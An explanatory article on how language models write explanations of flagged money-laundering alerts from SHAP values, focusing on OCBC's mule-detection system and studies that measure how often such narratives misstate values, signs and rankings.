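# Written explanations of flagged financial transactions by language models, and whether analysts can check them

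## From an alert to a written explanation

Banks monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, fraud and other financial crime, and they report suspicious activity to the authorities. Software does most of the monitoring, either by applying fixed rules to transactions or by using a statistical model to give each customer a risk score. A customer, account or transaction that crosses the threshold becomes an *alert*. A bank employee, the *analyst*, reviews the alert and decides whether to close it, watch the customer for a while or escalate the case. At the Singapore bank OCBC, a language model now writes the explanation that the analyst reads, and researchers elsewhere have built systems that draft the report to the authorities. These explanations and reports, called *narratives*, can contain several kinds of error, and an analyst with the customer's file open can catch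 only some of them.

### The path of an alert

In a hypothetical example, a customer has been with a bank for nine years. Over the past seven days, the customer received six times as much money as usual, from 41 senders. The customer's newest account is 12 days old.

A rule might catch this customer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OCBC's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive criminal money and pass it on. It gives as a typical rule a limit on transactions to new payees within a set number of days. An analyst who receives an alert from such a rule knows at once that the customer exceeded the limit. But rules are easy to evade. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the FFIEC manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a filter that flags only daily cash transactions above $10,000.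 People who want to avoid attention commonly deposit a little less than that, so the filter misses them.

A classifier, which is a statistical model trained on past cases, considers many features together. OCBC's uses 280, including the ratio of incoming to outgoing payments and the number of countries involved. Several moderately unusual features can add up to a high score even if none would break a rule, but the score comes without an explanation.

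Suppose the classifier puts the probability that the invented customer is a mule at 0.62, and the bank reviews everyone above 0.5, so an analyst receives an alert. According to Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the alert comes with the rule or score that triggered it, the transactions in the relevant period, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and, where they exist, notes on earlier cases. The analyst can also search the internet and commercial databases.

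None of this amounts to suspicion yet. A house sale, an inheritance or a gift can make an account look strange for a week, so FFIEC starts the filing deadline only when a review has found the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it. If the analyst's findings support a report, they usually go to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. A US bank must then file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if the activity is above certain amounts and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" an offence, in the wording of FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the US Treasury that receives these reports. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police.

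### Two texts for two readers

Language models can write for this process at two points, and the two texts have little in common beyond the customer they describe. One is a narrative for triage, the quick sorting of alerts. Its reader works inside the bank and can open the customer's record, so it can be very short. A five-sentence example from OCBC gives the customer's risk percentile, mentions 97 counterparties who paid in money over 180 days and payments out to nine countries, and ends by suggesting mule activity. The analyst reads it to learn why the alert deserves attention and where to look first.

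The reader of a SAR narrative is outside the bank and may know nothing about the customer. According to ABA Banking Journal (2019), the narrative must answer the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. Law enforcement agencies rely on the answers in their investigations, according to FinCEN's *SAR Narrative Guidance Package*, and no other part of the form summarises the suspicious activity. A bank may attach a spreadsheet of transactions, but the narrative has to make sense without it.

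Triage explanations also differ from SARs in the reasons they give. A triage explanation mainly describes what raised a model's score, such as a particular ratio. That information is of little use to an investigator reading a SAR, which explains why the bank finds the conduct suspicious.

Text can move from one stage to the other, though. Zhang and colleagues rated OCBC's narratives partly on whether an analyst could use them unchanged in an alert write-up. A mistake in triage can therefore enter the case file, and a SAR may later draw on that file. A mistaken closure leaves less of a record, because FinCEN does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, and a short statement is usually enough for banks that do.

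### How SHAP divides up a score

To explain a classifier's alert, the language model needs to know what drove the score. It usually gets this from SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from the theory of cooperative games. They start from the model's average output, which is the best prediction available if one knows nothing about the customer. This is the base value. Each feature then receives a positive or negative number, its SHAP value, and together these account for the whole distance between the base value and the model's output for the customer in question:

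f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the output for customer x, φ₀ is the base value, φ₁ is the contribution of the first feature, and M is the number of features.

At OCBC the output in this sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the customer is a mule. Say the invented customer's bank has a base value of −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. The inflows contribute +1.8, the 41 senders +1.2, the new account +0.9 and the nine-year relationship −0.4. The model has no other features. Then

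−3.0 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5

and log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62.

The contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentage points. Adding the inflows to the base value first raises the probability by 18 points, from 5 to 23 percent, but adding them after the senders raises it by 36 points, from 14 to 50 percent. If a narrative credits the inflows with a number of percentage points, that number therefore depends on an arbitrary order. OCBC's system also corrects the raw scores by Platt scaling, which fits a curve on held-out cases so that about 80 percent of customers with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be mules. The probability on the analyst's screen may thus differ from the one that the SHAP values add up to.

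The contributions themselves also depend on the order in which features are added, so SHAP averages over the possible orders. Suppose the invented bank's model has an expected output of −3.0 with no features known, −2.0 with only the inflows known, −2.6 with only the senders known, and 0.0 with both known. If the inflows are added first, they contribute 1.0 and the senders 2.0. If the senders are added first, they contribute 0.4 and the inflows 2.6. The averages are 1.8 for the inflows and 1.2 for the senders. (In this example, the other two features have the same effect wherever they come in the order.) So the 41 senders, which look like strong evidence in the SHAP table, would have moved the score by only 0.4 on their own. Most of their contribution comes from the combination with the sudden inflows. The table doesn't show this, so a language model working from it can't report it.

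Lundberg and Lee proved that only this kind of averaging meets all three of these conditions: the contributions sum to the output, an absent feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when its effect grows in a revised model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) argues for using SHAP on models built from decision trees, the type OCBC uses, because an earlier method for such models fails the third condition.

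The proof assumes that someone has already decided what the model outputs when some features are unknown, since an ordinary classifier cannot run with blanks in its input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's result leaves this choice open and that the choice matters. A program can fill the blanks with values typical of customers who resemble this one in the known features, or with values drawn from all customers. When features overlap, as inflows over seven days and over thirty days must, the two methods can give different SHAP values for the same model and customer. A narrative can therefore match its SHAP table exactly even though another reasonable choice of method would have produced different values.

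SHAP values also describe the model, not the customer's motives. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, demonstrate the difference with simulated data, where they know the true causes. Their model predicts whether subscribers will renew. SHAP shows that reporting more software bugs pushes the prediction towards renewal. In the simulation, reporting bugs has no effect on renewal and running into them makes it less likely, but heavy users who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often. Advertising also gets a positive SHAP value, although it has no effect in the simulation. Similarly, the −0.4 for a nine-year relationship means that the bank's model lowers this customer's score because of the relationship's length, not that loyalty keeps people honest. The +0.9 for the new account doesn't explain why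 the customer opened it.

### Values, signs and ranks

A language model receives the SHAP table for the invented customer and produces this:

> The score is high mainly because the customer received money from 41 senders. Inflows over the past seven days were also six times the usual level, and the customer opened a new account only 12 days ago. The customer has been with the bank for nine years, which is a further warning sign, because criminals value established accounts.

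It reads well. To measure how far such a text agrees with its source, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed three scores. A second language model, the extractor, turns the narrative into a small table that holds, for every feature mentioned, the value given, the direction of its influence and its place in the order of importance. A program then compares this table with the original:

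- **Value accuracy** is the share of stated feature values that are correct. A feature that the narrative mentions without a value drops out of the count.
- **Sign accuracy** is the share of features whose influence, up or down, the narrative gives correctly.
- **Rank accuracy** is the share of features that stand in their correct place when one orders them by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus.

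| Feature | Value in the record | SHAP value | Value in narrative | Direction in narrative | Place in narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflows, past 7 days | 6 times usual | +1.8 (1st) | correct | correct | 2nd, wrong |
| Senders | 41 | +1.2 (2nd) | correct | correct | 1st, wrong |
| Newest account | 12 days old | +0.9 (3rd) | correct | correct | 3rd, correct |
| Time as customer | 9 years | −0.4 (4th) | correct | wrong | 4th, correct |
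| **Accuracy** | | | **4 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

The rank score makes the narrative's mistake look worse than it is. The narrative swaps two adjacent features, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that one such swap counts as two errors because both features end up in the wrong place. They mention more lenient alternatives, such as measures that compare features in pairs. On such a measure, the narrative gets five of six pairs in the right order. The rank score also ignores how much the contributions differ in size. Reversing contributions of 1.20 and 1.19 would lower the score as much as swapping the inflows and the senders does here, although nobody would be misled.

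The sign error is more serious. If nine years as a customer had contributed +0.4, the log-odds would have been 1.3 and the probability about 0.79, so the narrative describes a customer whom the model would have rated considerably riskier. It also counts the only point in the customer's favour against them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call a statement like this, which sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values, a plausible falsehood. In the narratives they studied, about credit, jobs and education, such falsehoods usually presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision, as this one does.

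An analyst who checks the narrative against the customer's record will find that the 41 senders, the inflows at six times the usual level, the account opened 12 days ago and the nine-year relationship all match. The analyst can find the two mistakes only by also comparing the narrative with the SHAP table line by line. The narrative was meant to spare analysts this work. OCBC had first shown its analysts charts of the SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret.

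### Three questions about one text

Whether the narrative is right thus breaks down into three questions, and a yes to one of them settles neither of the others.

The analyst can use the bank's own systems to check whether the text matches the customer's record. In a suspicious activity report, this check matters most, because investigators will act on the names, dates and amounts.

In practice, a narrative is called *faithful* to the model's reasons if it agrees with the SHAP table. This test shows that the text matches those reasons only if the table is a true account of the model, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state openly that they assume it is. This is a real assumption, because the SHAP values depend on how unknown features are filled in. For an alert that came from a rule, checking the text against the reasons is nearly trivial, since anyone can read the rule.

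*Is the suspicion correct?* Suppose the 41 senders were wedding guests and the customer opened the new account to hold their gifts. The alert would then be mistaken, even if the narrative explained it faithfully, with every value, sign and rank correct. A flawed narrative, like the one above, might also concern an actual mule. An analyst who escalated the case because of it would be right to escalate, but for a partly wrong reason.

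Whether the suspicion is correct is also the hardest of these matters to measure. Banks don't have to confirm the crime, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Researchers therefore often use an analyst's verdict as a proxy for the truth. OCBC's training data combine police seizure orders with cases that analysts had confirmed or cleared, and its main measure of success is the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a narrative may sway the analyst who reads it. To the extent that it does, the verdict is no longer an independent test of the alert.

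### Invented facts and omissions

The accuracy scores miss two further faults. Suppose the narrative also mentioned two senders with fraud convictions, though neither the record nor the SHAP table contains anything about them. The formula of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leaves out any feature that does not exist in the data, so the invention would not lower the score. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) treats the mention of a feature outside the SHAP table as a breach of faithfulness, but its automatic check uses the same three comparisons. Torres and colleagues count such inventions separately, as sentences that introduce people or facts found in none of the cited evidence.

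An analyst can look for a conviction and find none, but cannot check the clause "because criminals value established accounts" in the same way, since it is a general assumption and not a fact about this customer. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked their models to add short suggestions like this to enrich the explanations, and they judge the suggestions on plausibility, separately from faithfulness. OCBC's instructions forbid speculation beyond the data supplied. The invented narrative supports OCBC's stricter policy, because the assumption about criminals makes the reversed sign believable.

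Omissions can improve a narrative's scores. Deleting the sentence about the nine-year relationship raises sign accuracy from 3 of 4 to 3 of 3, but the analyst loses the only point in the customer's favor. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore report completeness separately, as the share of the most influential features that appear in the narrative, which is 3 of 4 after the deletion. OCBC's evaluators use "completeness" to mean whether the narrative covers the striking signals, especially raw values higher than those of 90 percent of the training population. Nine years with a bank is not unusual, so a narrative could omit it and lose little on OCBC's scale.

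Some omissions occur before the language model starts writing. OCBC gives the model only the ten largest of a customer's 280 SHAP values, to keep the instructions short. Across 400 scored customers, the 15 features with the most influence overall accounted for about 46 percent of the total. The ten largest in a single case may well account for a bigger share than that, but the other features still affect the score, and the narrative cannot mention them.

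## A Singapore bank's explanations of money mule alerts

People in Singapore reported 19,665 scams in the first half of 2025, with losses of S$456.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* (2025). Scammers often move the money through accounts they have bought. Since October 2025, the police can cut mules off from online banking, cards and cash machines and bar them from taking out new phone lines. They can do this before any conviction if someone is under investigation and they think that person is likely to help with further scams. About 1,200 people were under such restrictions in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities* (2026), and the major retail banks use their own software to find and freeze potential mule accounts. An analyst who confirms a mistaken alert could therefore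 seriously harm an innocent customer.

OCBC's system produces money mule alerts and explains them. Zhang and nine colleagues at OCBC described it for a finance workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. A classifier gives each customer a score, SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score, and a language model describes the largest contributions in writing.

### The classifier and its labels

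The bank first gathers each customer's transactions, onboarding records, device data and watchlist entries, and computes 280 features from them. Most are simple summaries over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days, such as the number of incoming payments, their total, or the number of different senders. Others are ratios, such as the credit-to-debit ratio, which divides the money a customer received by the money they paid out, and a velocity ratio, which compares the past week with the past 180 days to detect a sudden surge. A small group describes the customer, including age, length of relationship, number of open accounts, days since the newest account opened, and police orders received.

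LightGBM, a widely used program for building classifiers, combines all this into one score. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier ones' errors. OCBC started with 2,176 labelled records, 1,680 of mules and 496 of customers whom analysts had cleared. Because mules are rare, the bank added unreviewed customers as negative examples until there were five negatives for every mule. If that ratio holds for the whole dataset, about 7,900 of the 8,400 negatives are customers no analyst had reviewed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these customers may be undetected mules.

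The positive labels aren't certain either. Some are based on police seizure orders, which require suspicion rather than a conviction. The police freeze an account when they have "reason to suspect" that its money comes from illicit activity, as the minister explained in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Access to funds and recourse for individuals with frozen bank accounts* (2026).

The features also include police orders. If the order that led the bank to label a customer a "mule" is also one of that customer's features, the classifier can partly infer the label from it. Zhang and colleagues train on earlier customers and test on later ones to prevent leaks, but this split doesn't prevent a leak within a single customer's data, and they don't mention excluding the order behind the label. The effect is probably small on average, because no police feature is among the 15 most influential.

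Each week the classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and the analysts can investigate about 100 of them. OCBC sends the analysts cases that score above 0.8. In a test on four weeks of cases from December 2025, 91 percent of the cases above this threshold were labelled as mules, and 82 percent of the labelled mules were above it. The test covered only cases that someone had reviewed, so the 82 percent figure leaves out any mule who never came to an analyst's attention.

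### The prompt in the text and the prompt in the appendix

For each alert, OCBC computes all 280 SHAP values and keeps the ten furthest from zero. The language model receives the name of each of the ten corresponding features, a short explanation of what it means, the customer's value and the SHAP value. It also receives each feature's median and 90th percentile across all cases, so it can describe a value as "higher than typical". The input also includes the customer's overall score and percentile.

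The model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 with open weights that anyone can download and run. OCBC runs it on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, so that customer data never leaves the bank.

Zhang and colleagues describe four limits on what the model may write. It may cite only features from the ten it receives, it must not speculate beyond the case data, it must name the features behind every red flag, and it must answer in a fixed JSON format, a structure of labelled fields that a program can read. Their appendix prints the prompt, which they say they used in testing and in production. Its instructions call for the fixed format, plain language and simplicity, but they don't prohibit speculation or citing other features. If the model receives these two rules at all, they must be in the format specification that comes after the instructions.

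A change over time could explain the difference, since the team reports that errors in testing "motivated stricter prompt constraints". But then the printed prompt would not be the one now in production, contrary to the appendix. This matters to a bank that wants to copy the system, because the limits on speculation are one of only two safeguards for the narratives, and it is unclear whether the published results come from a model that had them.

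The printed instructions also make the model more likely to present a feature that lowered the score as a red flag. They cast the model as a specialist in detecting mules and tell it to "identify potential suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score, with no request for features that lowered it. The ten largest SHAP values can easily include negative ones, and a model that follows the instructions has to leave those features out or list them as red flags, which an analyst will take as reasons for suspicion.

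### Three models on 20 alerts

OCBC compared three open-weight models before choosing one. It gave each model the same 20 alerts, all of which analysts had confirmed as mules. Evaluators then rated each narrative from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, typology plausibility, completeness and actionability, without knowing which model had written it. For factual accuracy, the numbers, percentiles and feature descriptions had to match the input, and the narrative could not cite features outside the ten or invent SHAP values. For typology plausibility, each red flag had to link a real pattern in the data to a known kind of mule behaviour, such as passing money straight through or reviving a dormant account. Evaluators judged completeness by how well the narrative covered the striking signals, and actionability by whether an analyst could paste the red flags into a write-up.

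| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (1–5) | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Typology plausibility (1–5) | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Actionability (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Red flags per alert | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

An average of 4.20 doesn't show how many narratives contained an error. If each narrative received one whole-number score, the average could come from sixteen perfect narratives and four with the lowest possible score, or from four perfect narratives and sixteen that scored 4. In the first case, an analyst could fully trust most of the narratives but would be badly misled by one in five. In the second, most would have a small flaw. Zhang and colleagues publish only the averages, without the number of evaluators or how far they agreed. With 20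 alerts, a few bad narratives could account for much of the gap between the first two models.

The definition of factual accuracy also omits the direction of a feature's influence, although it covers values, percentiles and invented numbers. Some evaluators may have marked down a narrative that presented a reassuring feature as a warning, but the definition didn't require them to. Such a narrative could even score well on the plausibility scale if the false warning resembled known mule behaviour.

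The chosen model is the most accurate but not the most complete. It raises the fewest red flags, which gives it fewer chances to make errors and may partly explain its lead in accuracy. But raising more red flags doesn't guarantee completeness, since Gemma raises the most and still covers the striking signals least well.

The most common fault across all three models was overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. The team gives +0.34 as an example of a SHAP value for a surge in incoming money. Because SHAP values at OCBC are in log-odds, a contribution of 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by 1.4. If a narrative gave it as 3.4, the surge would seem to multiply the odds by 30. An analyst can't catch this error by checking the customer's record, which contains no SHAP values.

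The models also often misread credit-to-debit ratios. A ratio close to 1 means that about as much money left the account as came in, which is typical of a mule who passes money on. A ratio of 10 means that most of the money stayed, so it is wrong to assume that a higher ratio is always more suspicious. These ratios are among the most influential features in OCBC's classifier, after the customer's age and two features about accounts, so the models often have to explain them. Analysts can check this mistake more easily, because the transactions show how much money came in and went out.

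Zhang and colleagues also ruled out Gemma because they considered 40 seconds per alert uneconomical. For the 302 alerts they report each month, Gemma would need less than three and a half hours of computing time, and gpt-oss-120b about half an hour. Accuracy is a much better reason for rejecting Gemma, unless the bank plans to explain far more alerts than its analysts can review.

Their explanation for the differences in speed is also incomplete. They point out that gpt-oss-120b writes less and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the numbers as 5.1 billion out of 116.8 billion. But the second model uses even fewer, 3 billion out of 80 billion according to its developer, Qwen, and it took more than three times as long while raising only a fifth more red flags. Memory may be part of the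 reason. OpenAI compressed most of its model's parameters to about four bits each, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. At the usual 16 bits, Qwen's model would take up 160 gigabytes, so OCBC must have compressed it or kept part of it in slower memory.

A more basic limitation is that all 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules. A list of red flags is appropriate for a mule, but if the customer is innocent, a good narrative would also give the analyst reasons to doubt the alert, such as a long relationship with the bank that had lowered the score. The test can't show whether any of the models would do this, or how convincing their red flags sound when the suspicion is wrong.

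### More alerts and a higher yield

Zhang and colleagues report on one month of production use, during which three full-time analysts worked with the system. Analysts confirmed 89 percent of reviewed alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the old rules, while the number of alerts per month rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month and unconfirmed alerts fell from about 82 to 33. The team also reports 60 percent additional detection "beyond existing review workflows", but it doesn't show the calculation, and the monthly figures imply an increase of more than 100 percent.

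The figures don't quite match. According to another part of the paper, the analysts reviewed 100 cases a week during the four weeks of December 2025 and confirmed 89 percent of them. That would be 400 cases, not 302. Perhaps some customers came up in more than one week, or the two numbers refer to different periods. The yield is the same in both places, so the discrepancy affects the number of mules the system found but not the comparison with the rules.

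The improvement is evidence for the classifier more than for the narratives. OCBC introduced both in the same system when it replaced the rules, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But the narratives probably contributed little, because the classifier chooses the customers before the language model writes about them. A narrative can change only the analyst's verdict. It could raise the yield by helping the analyst recognise a mule they would otherwise have missed, or by persuading them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule.

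To find out which of these happens, OCBC could show analysts the narrative for a random half of the alerts and only the SHAP chart for the other half. It could then compare the analysts' speed and verdicts between the two halves, and later check the verdicts against evidence that no narrative had influenced, such as new police orders. Zhang and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

The evidence for the narratives comes from feedback sessions with analysts. They said the texts made triage less tiring and helped them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also liked that the narratives drew their attention to "non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". They found alerts useful even for customers with little money moving through their accounts, because suspicious transactions often follow and the bank could watch these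 customers for a few weeks. These comments are a good reason to think that analysts prefer text to charts. They don't show that the texts are correct, and analysts who judge plausibility quickly could easily miss a well-written mistake.

The analysts might have time for a more careful check. If three people handle 302 alerts a month, each reviews about five per working day. Comparing a short narrative with a table of ten SHAP values for each alert would take a small part of the day. Analysts had to know how the bank had defined each feature to read the SHAP charts it used before. The paper does not make clear whether they can still open such a chart next to the narrative.

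### A customer of "over 32 years"

The appendix contains two narratives from production, both about customers whom analysts confirmed as mules. The first is about a customer whose transactions in the past seven days were unusually high compared with the past 180. The customer has five open accounts, one of them recent, and "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)". According to the narrative, these details combined with the surge could point to an attempt "to use established accounts for illicit purposes".

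The 32 years may be the customer's age rather than the length of the banking relationship. This is an inference, because OCBC has not published the input for the case. "Entity" is a strange word for a long-standing customer, and "has been around" is a strange way to describe a banking relationship. Both would make more sense if the model was describing a feature called `days_since_birth`, the customer's age in days. On average, this feature has the most influence on OCBC's classifier. The number of open accounts comes second and the days since the newest account opened come third, and the narrative mentions both. The length of the relationship is not among the top 15. A single case can differ from the average, however, so the customer may have been with the bank for 32 years.

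If 32 is an age, the narrative gives no evidence that the accounts are established, so its story about them is unsupported. It may also have the direction of the effect wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that higher age tends to raise the score, so being only 32 may have lowered this customer's. Readers would also not learn from the narrative that age contributed to the alert. The team names customer age as a possible source of discrimination that needs monitoring, but someone checking the narratives for it would see only a remark about an old account and have no reason to object.

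An analyst could clear up the question by looking at the customer's profile. Most of the narrative is harder to check, because its only figures about the customer are 5 and 32. The rest consists of phrases like "significantly higher than typical" and "relatively short". The surge appears in all three red flags, first alone and then combined with something else, so a hurried reader may mistake one piece of evidence for three. The third flag also treats a newly opened account as a sign of "a sudden increase in account activity", although a customer can open an account and leave it unused.

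The second narrative, about the customer with 97 counterparties, is more concrete because an analyst can look up the numbers of counterparties and countries. It also lists the number of open accounts as "also a contributing factor", but doesn't give the number. In this classifier both very few and very many accounts raise the score, so the analyst can't tell from the narrative which one applied here. "The age of the account", mentioned at the end, is unclear in the same way, since either a new account or an old one could seem suspicious.

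### Low activity as a warning sign

The second narrative also lists "a relatively low total transaction value" as evidence against the customer. It is doubtful that the classifier treated it that way. Zhang and colleagues write that, for their classifier in general, lower activity and smaller incoming payments "consistently shift SHAP values negative", and they define a negative SHAP value as one that lowers the probability that a customer is a mule. If this was true for this customer, the low total counted in the customer's favour, and the narrative contains a plausible falsehood of the kind that Van den Bulck and colleagues describe.

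In the same sentence, however, Zhang and colleagues seem to reverse the sign themselves. They conclude from the negative SHAP values that "financially inactive accounts are a stronger mule signal than volume-driven behaviour". But under their definition, if low activity makes the SHAP values negative, the classifier rates inactive customers as safer. Either the conclusion is wrong or the SHAP values were not negative.

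The paper's chart of SHAP values may have caused the confusion. Each dot stands for one customer, and dots further to the right raise the score more. According to the caption, red dots are contributions that raise the risk and blue dots are contributions that lower it. But according to the documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the standard version of this chart uses colour for the value of the feature itself, with blue for low values. Suppose OCBC used the standard version and the inactive customers are blue dots on the right. Readers could then correctly infer from the dots' position that inactivity raises the score, but mistake the blue for a negative contribution because of the caption. The team's sentence would combine both readings, its conclusion would be right, and the narrative about the low transaction value might be right too.

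Common sense about mules is consistent with either result. A mule may make a burst of payments while passing money on, or leave the account quiet while waiting for the first transfer. The evaluators' list of recognised patterns included both sudden spikes and dormant accounts that become active again. A narrative with a reversed sign can therefore sound reasonable to an experienced analyst, and apparently the system's builders can make the same mistake.

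### Safeguards

Besides the prompt, OCBC relies on people to keep the narratives accurate. Experts at the bank periodically rate narratives using a form in the analysts' triage program. They look for factual inconsistencies, discriminatory wording and language that pushes too hard for escalation. The bank also doesn't allow action against a customer based on a narrative alone, and a trained analyst makes the final decision. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many narratives the experts have reviewed or how many errors they found, but acknowledge that narratives can still contain "plausible-sounding statements that subtly misrepresent the underlying SHAP evidence".

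A periodic review can reveal a common kind of error, and the bank can then change the prompt, but this comes too late for an analyst who has already decided a case based on a faulty narrative. Catching errors before an analyst reads them would require a critic, a second model or program that checks each narrative, and the team describes none. Some checks would be easy to add because OCBC's output format is supposed to attach feature names to every red flag. A program could look up those features in the SHAP table and compare any numbers in the text, much as the rule-based comparison of He and Martens does. This would catch a SHAP value that is ten times too large. To catch a reversed sign, the program would also need the direction the narrative gives for each feature, so OCBC would have to add a field for it or use an extractor.

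## How models misstate the reasons they are given

OCBC's test on 20 alerts did not count reversed signs, so it can't show how often a model turns a point in the customer's favour into a warning. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues published such a count and described what had gone wrong in the faulty narratives. Their narratives explain why people were refused credit, promotions or law school places, or why students were sent to remedial classes, and none of their data concerns money laundering.

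The task is otherwise much like OCBC's. A bank shouldn't expect the same error rates, because these depend on the features and the prompt. But the situations that misled the models, such as a SHAP value that contradicts common sense, can also arise with bank customers.

The researchers used four public datasets: 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of 1,174 employees in Saudi Arabia, records of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of 20,427 law students. They trained a classifier on each dataset without protected attributes such as sex, age and race. They then chose 100 people per dataset who had received an adverse decision. Some of these decisions are hypothetical. In the Saudi data, for example, the classifier predicts that an employee will leave, and the researchers assume that the employer therefore denies a promotion.

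Five language models then wrote a narrative of up to 250 words for each person. The models received the person's features, the averages or distributions of those features among people with a favourable decision, the predicted probability and the three largest SHAP values. The prompt included an explanation of positive and negative SHAP values and an instruction to give the direction of each of the three features.

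### Correct numbers, reversed directions

| Model | Open weights | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large | yes | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | $0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | yes | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | $0.10 |

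All five models copied numbers well, each giving at least nine in ten feature values correctly on every dataset. They had no opportunity to exaggerate SHAP values, the most common fault at OCBC, because the prompt told them to leave those values out of the text. Most rank errors were fairly mild, since 82 percent put the right three features in the wrong order.

The models differed most in sign accuracy, or how often they correctly stated the direction of a feature's effect. With three features per narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed a direction about once in every 24 narratives, and GPT-4o mini almost once per narrative. Nearly all the numbers in GPT-4o mini's narratives were correct, so an analyst who spot-checked them could easily conclude that the explanations were correct too.

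In 86 percent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models misrepresented between 51 and 59 percent of all favourable features this way, which is slightly worse than random guessing, while Claude misrepresented 3 percent. For a bank, this is the worse kind of sign error, because an analyst needs the favourable features to recognise a mistaken alert.

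These figures rely on an extractor, a version of Grok 4.20. The researchers chose it partly because its developer, xAI, had made none of the five models tested. They checked its extractions from 100 randomly chosen narratives by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six errors concerned a sign. An error rate of one sign in roughly 300 makes little difference to the result for GPT-4o mini, which got more than a quarter of its signs wrong, but it could account for a noticeable part of Claude's 1.4 percent error rate.

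### When the SHAP table contradicts common sense

Van den Bulck and colleagues trace the plausible falsehoods to two mechanisms. In one, the model relies on its expectations instead of the data. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That belief is reasonable for employees in general, but this classifier hadn't learned it.

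The German loan data contain three favourable values that sound bad: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a "critical" credit history. Together they account for 43 percent of the sign errors in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 to 94 percent of cases. In one narrative, Claude explained to the applicant that the "critical" history did no harm, since over 40 percent of approved borrowers had the same one. GPT-4o mini had the same kind of information about approved borrowers, so a lack of context doesn't explain its errors.

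GPT-4o mini's sign accuracy was 89 percent on the law school data, compared with 61 percent on the loan data, probably because grades and admission test scores usually affect the outcome in the direction one would expect. A model can therefore score well on such data without reading the signs reliably, and a bank that tests a model only on straightforward cases will overestimate its accuracy.

These explanations come from reading faulty narratives, but an earlier experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues offers more direct evidence. They reversed every sign and the order of importance in real SHAP tables, then gave the altered tables to four large models. Depending on the model, 15 to 31 percent of the signs in the narratives matched the original, sensible direction. About 4 percent would have matched if the models had followed the altered tables as closely as they followed the real ones.

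In the student data, the models most often "corrected" the entry for the number of classes a student had failed in the past. An altered table could imply that past failures help a student pass. The cases and the prompt stayed the same, so the implausible tables must have caused the additional errors. But no bank would produce a table in which every sign is wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that implausible tables cause errors than of how often this happens in practice.

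Models can misstate the reasons they are given even when the tables are unaltered. In an example from He and Martens, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative listed it as a disadvantage.

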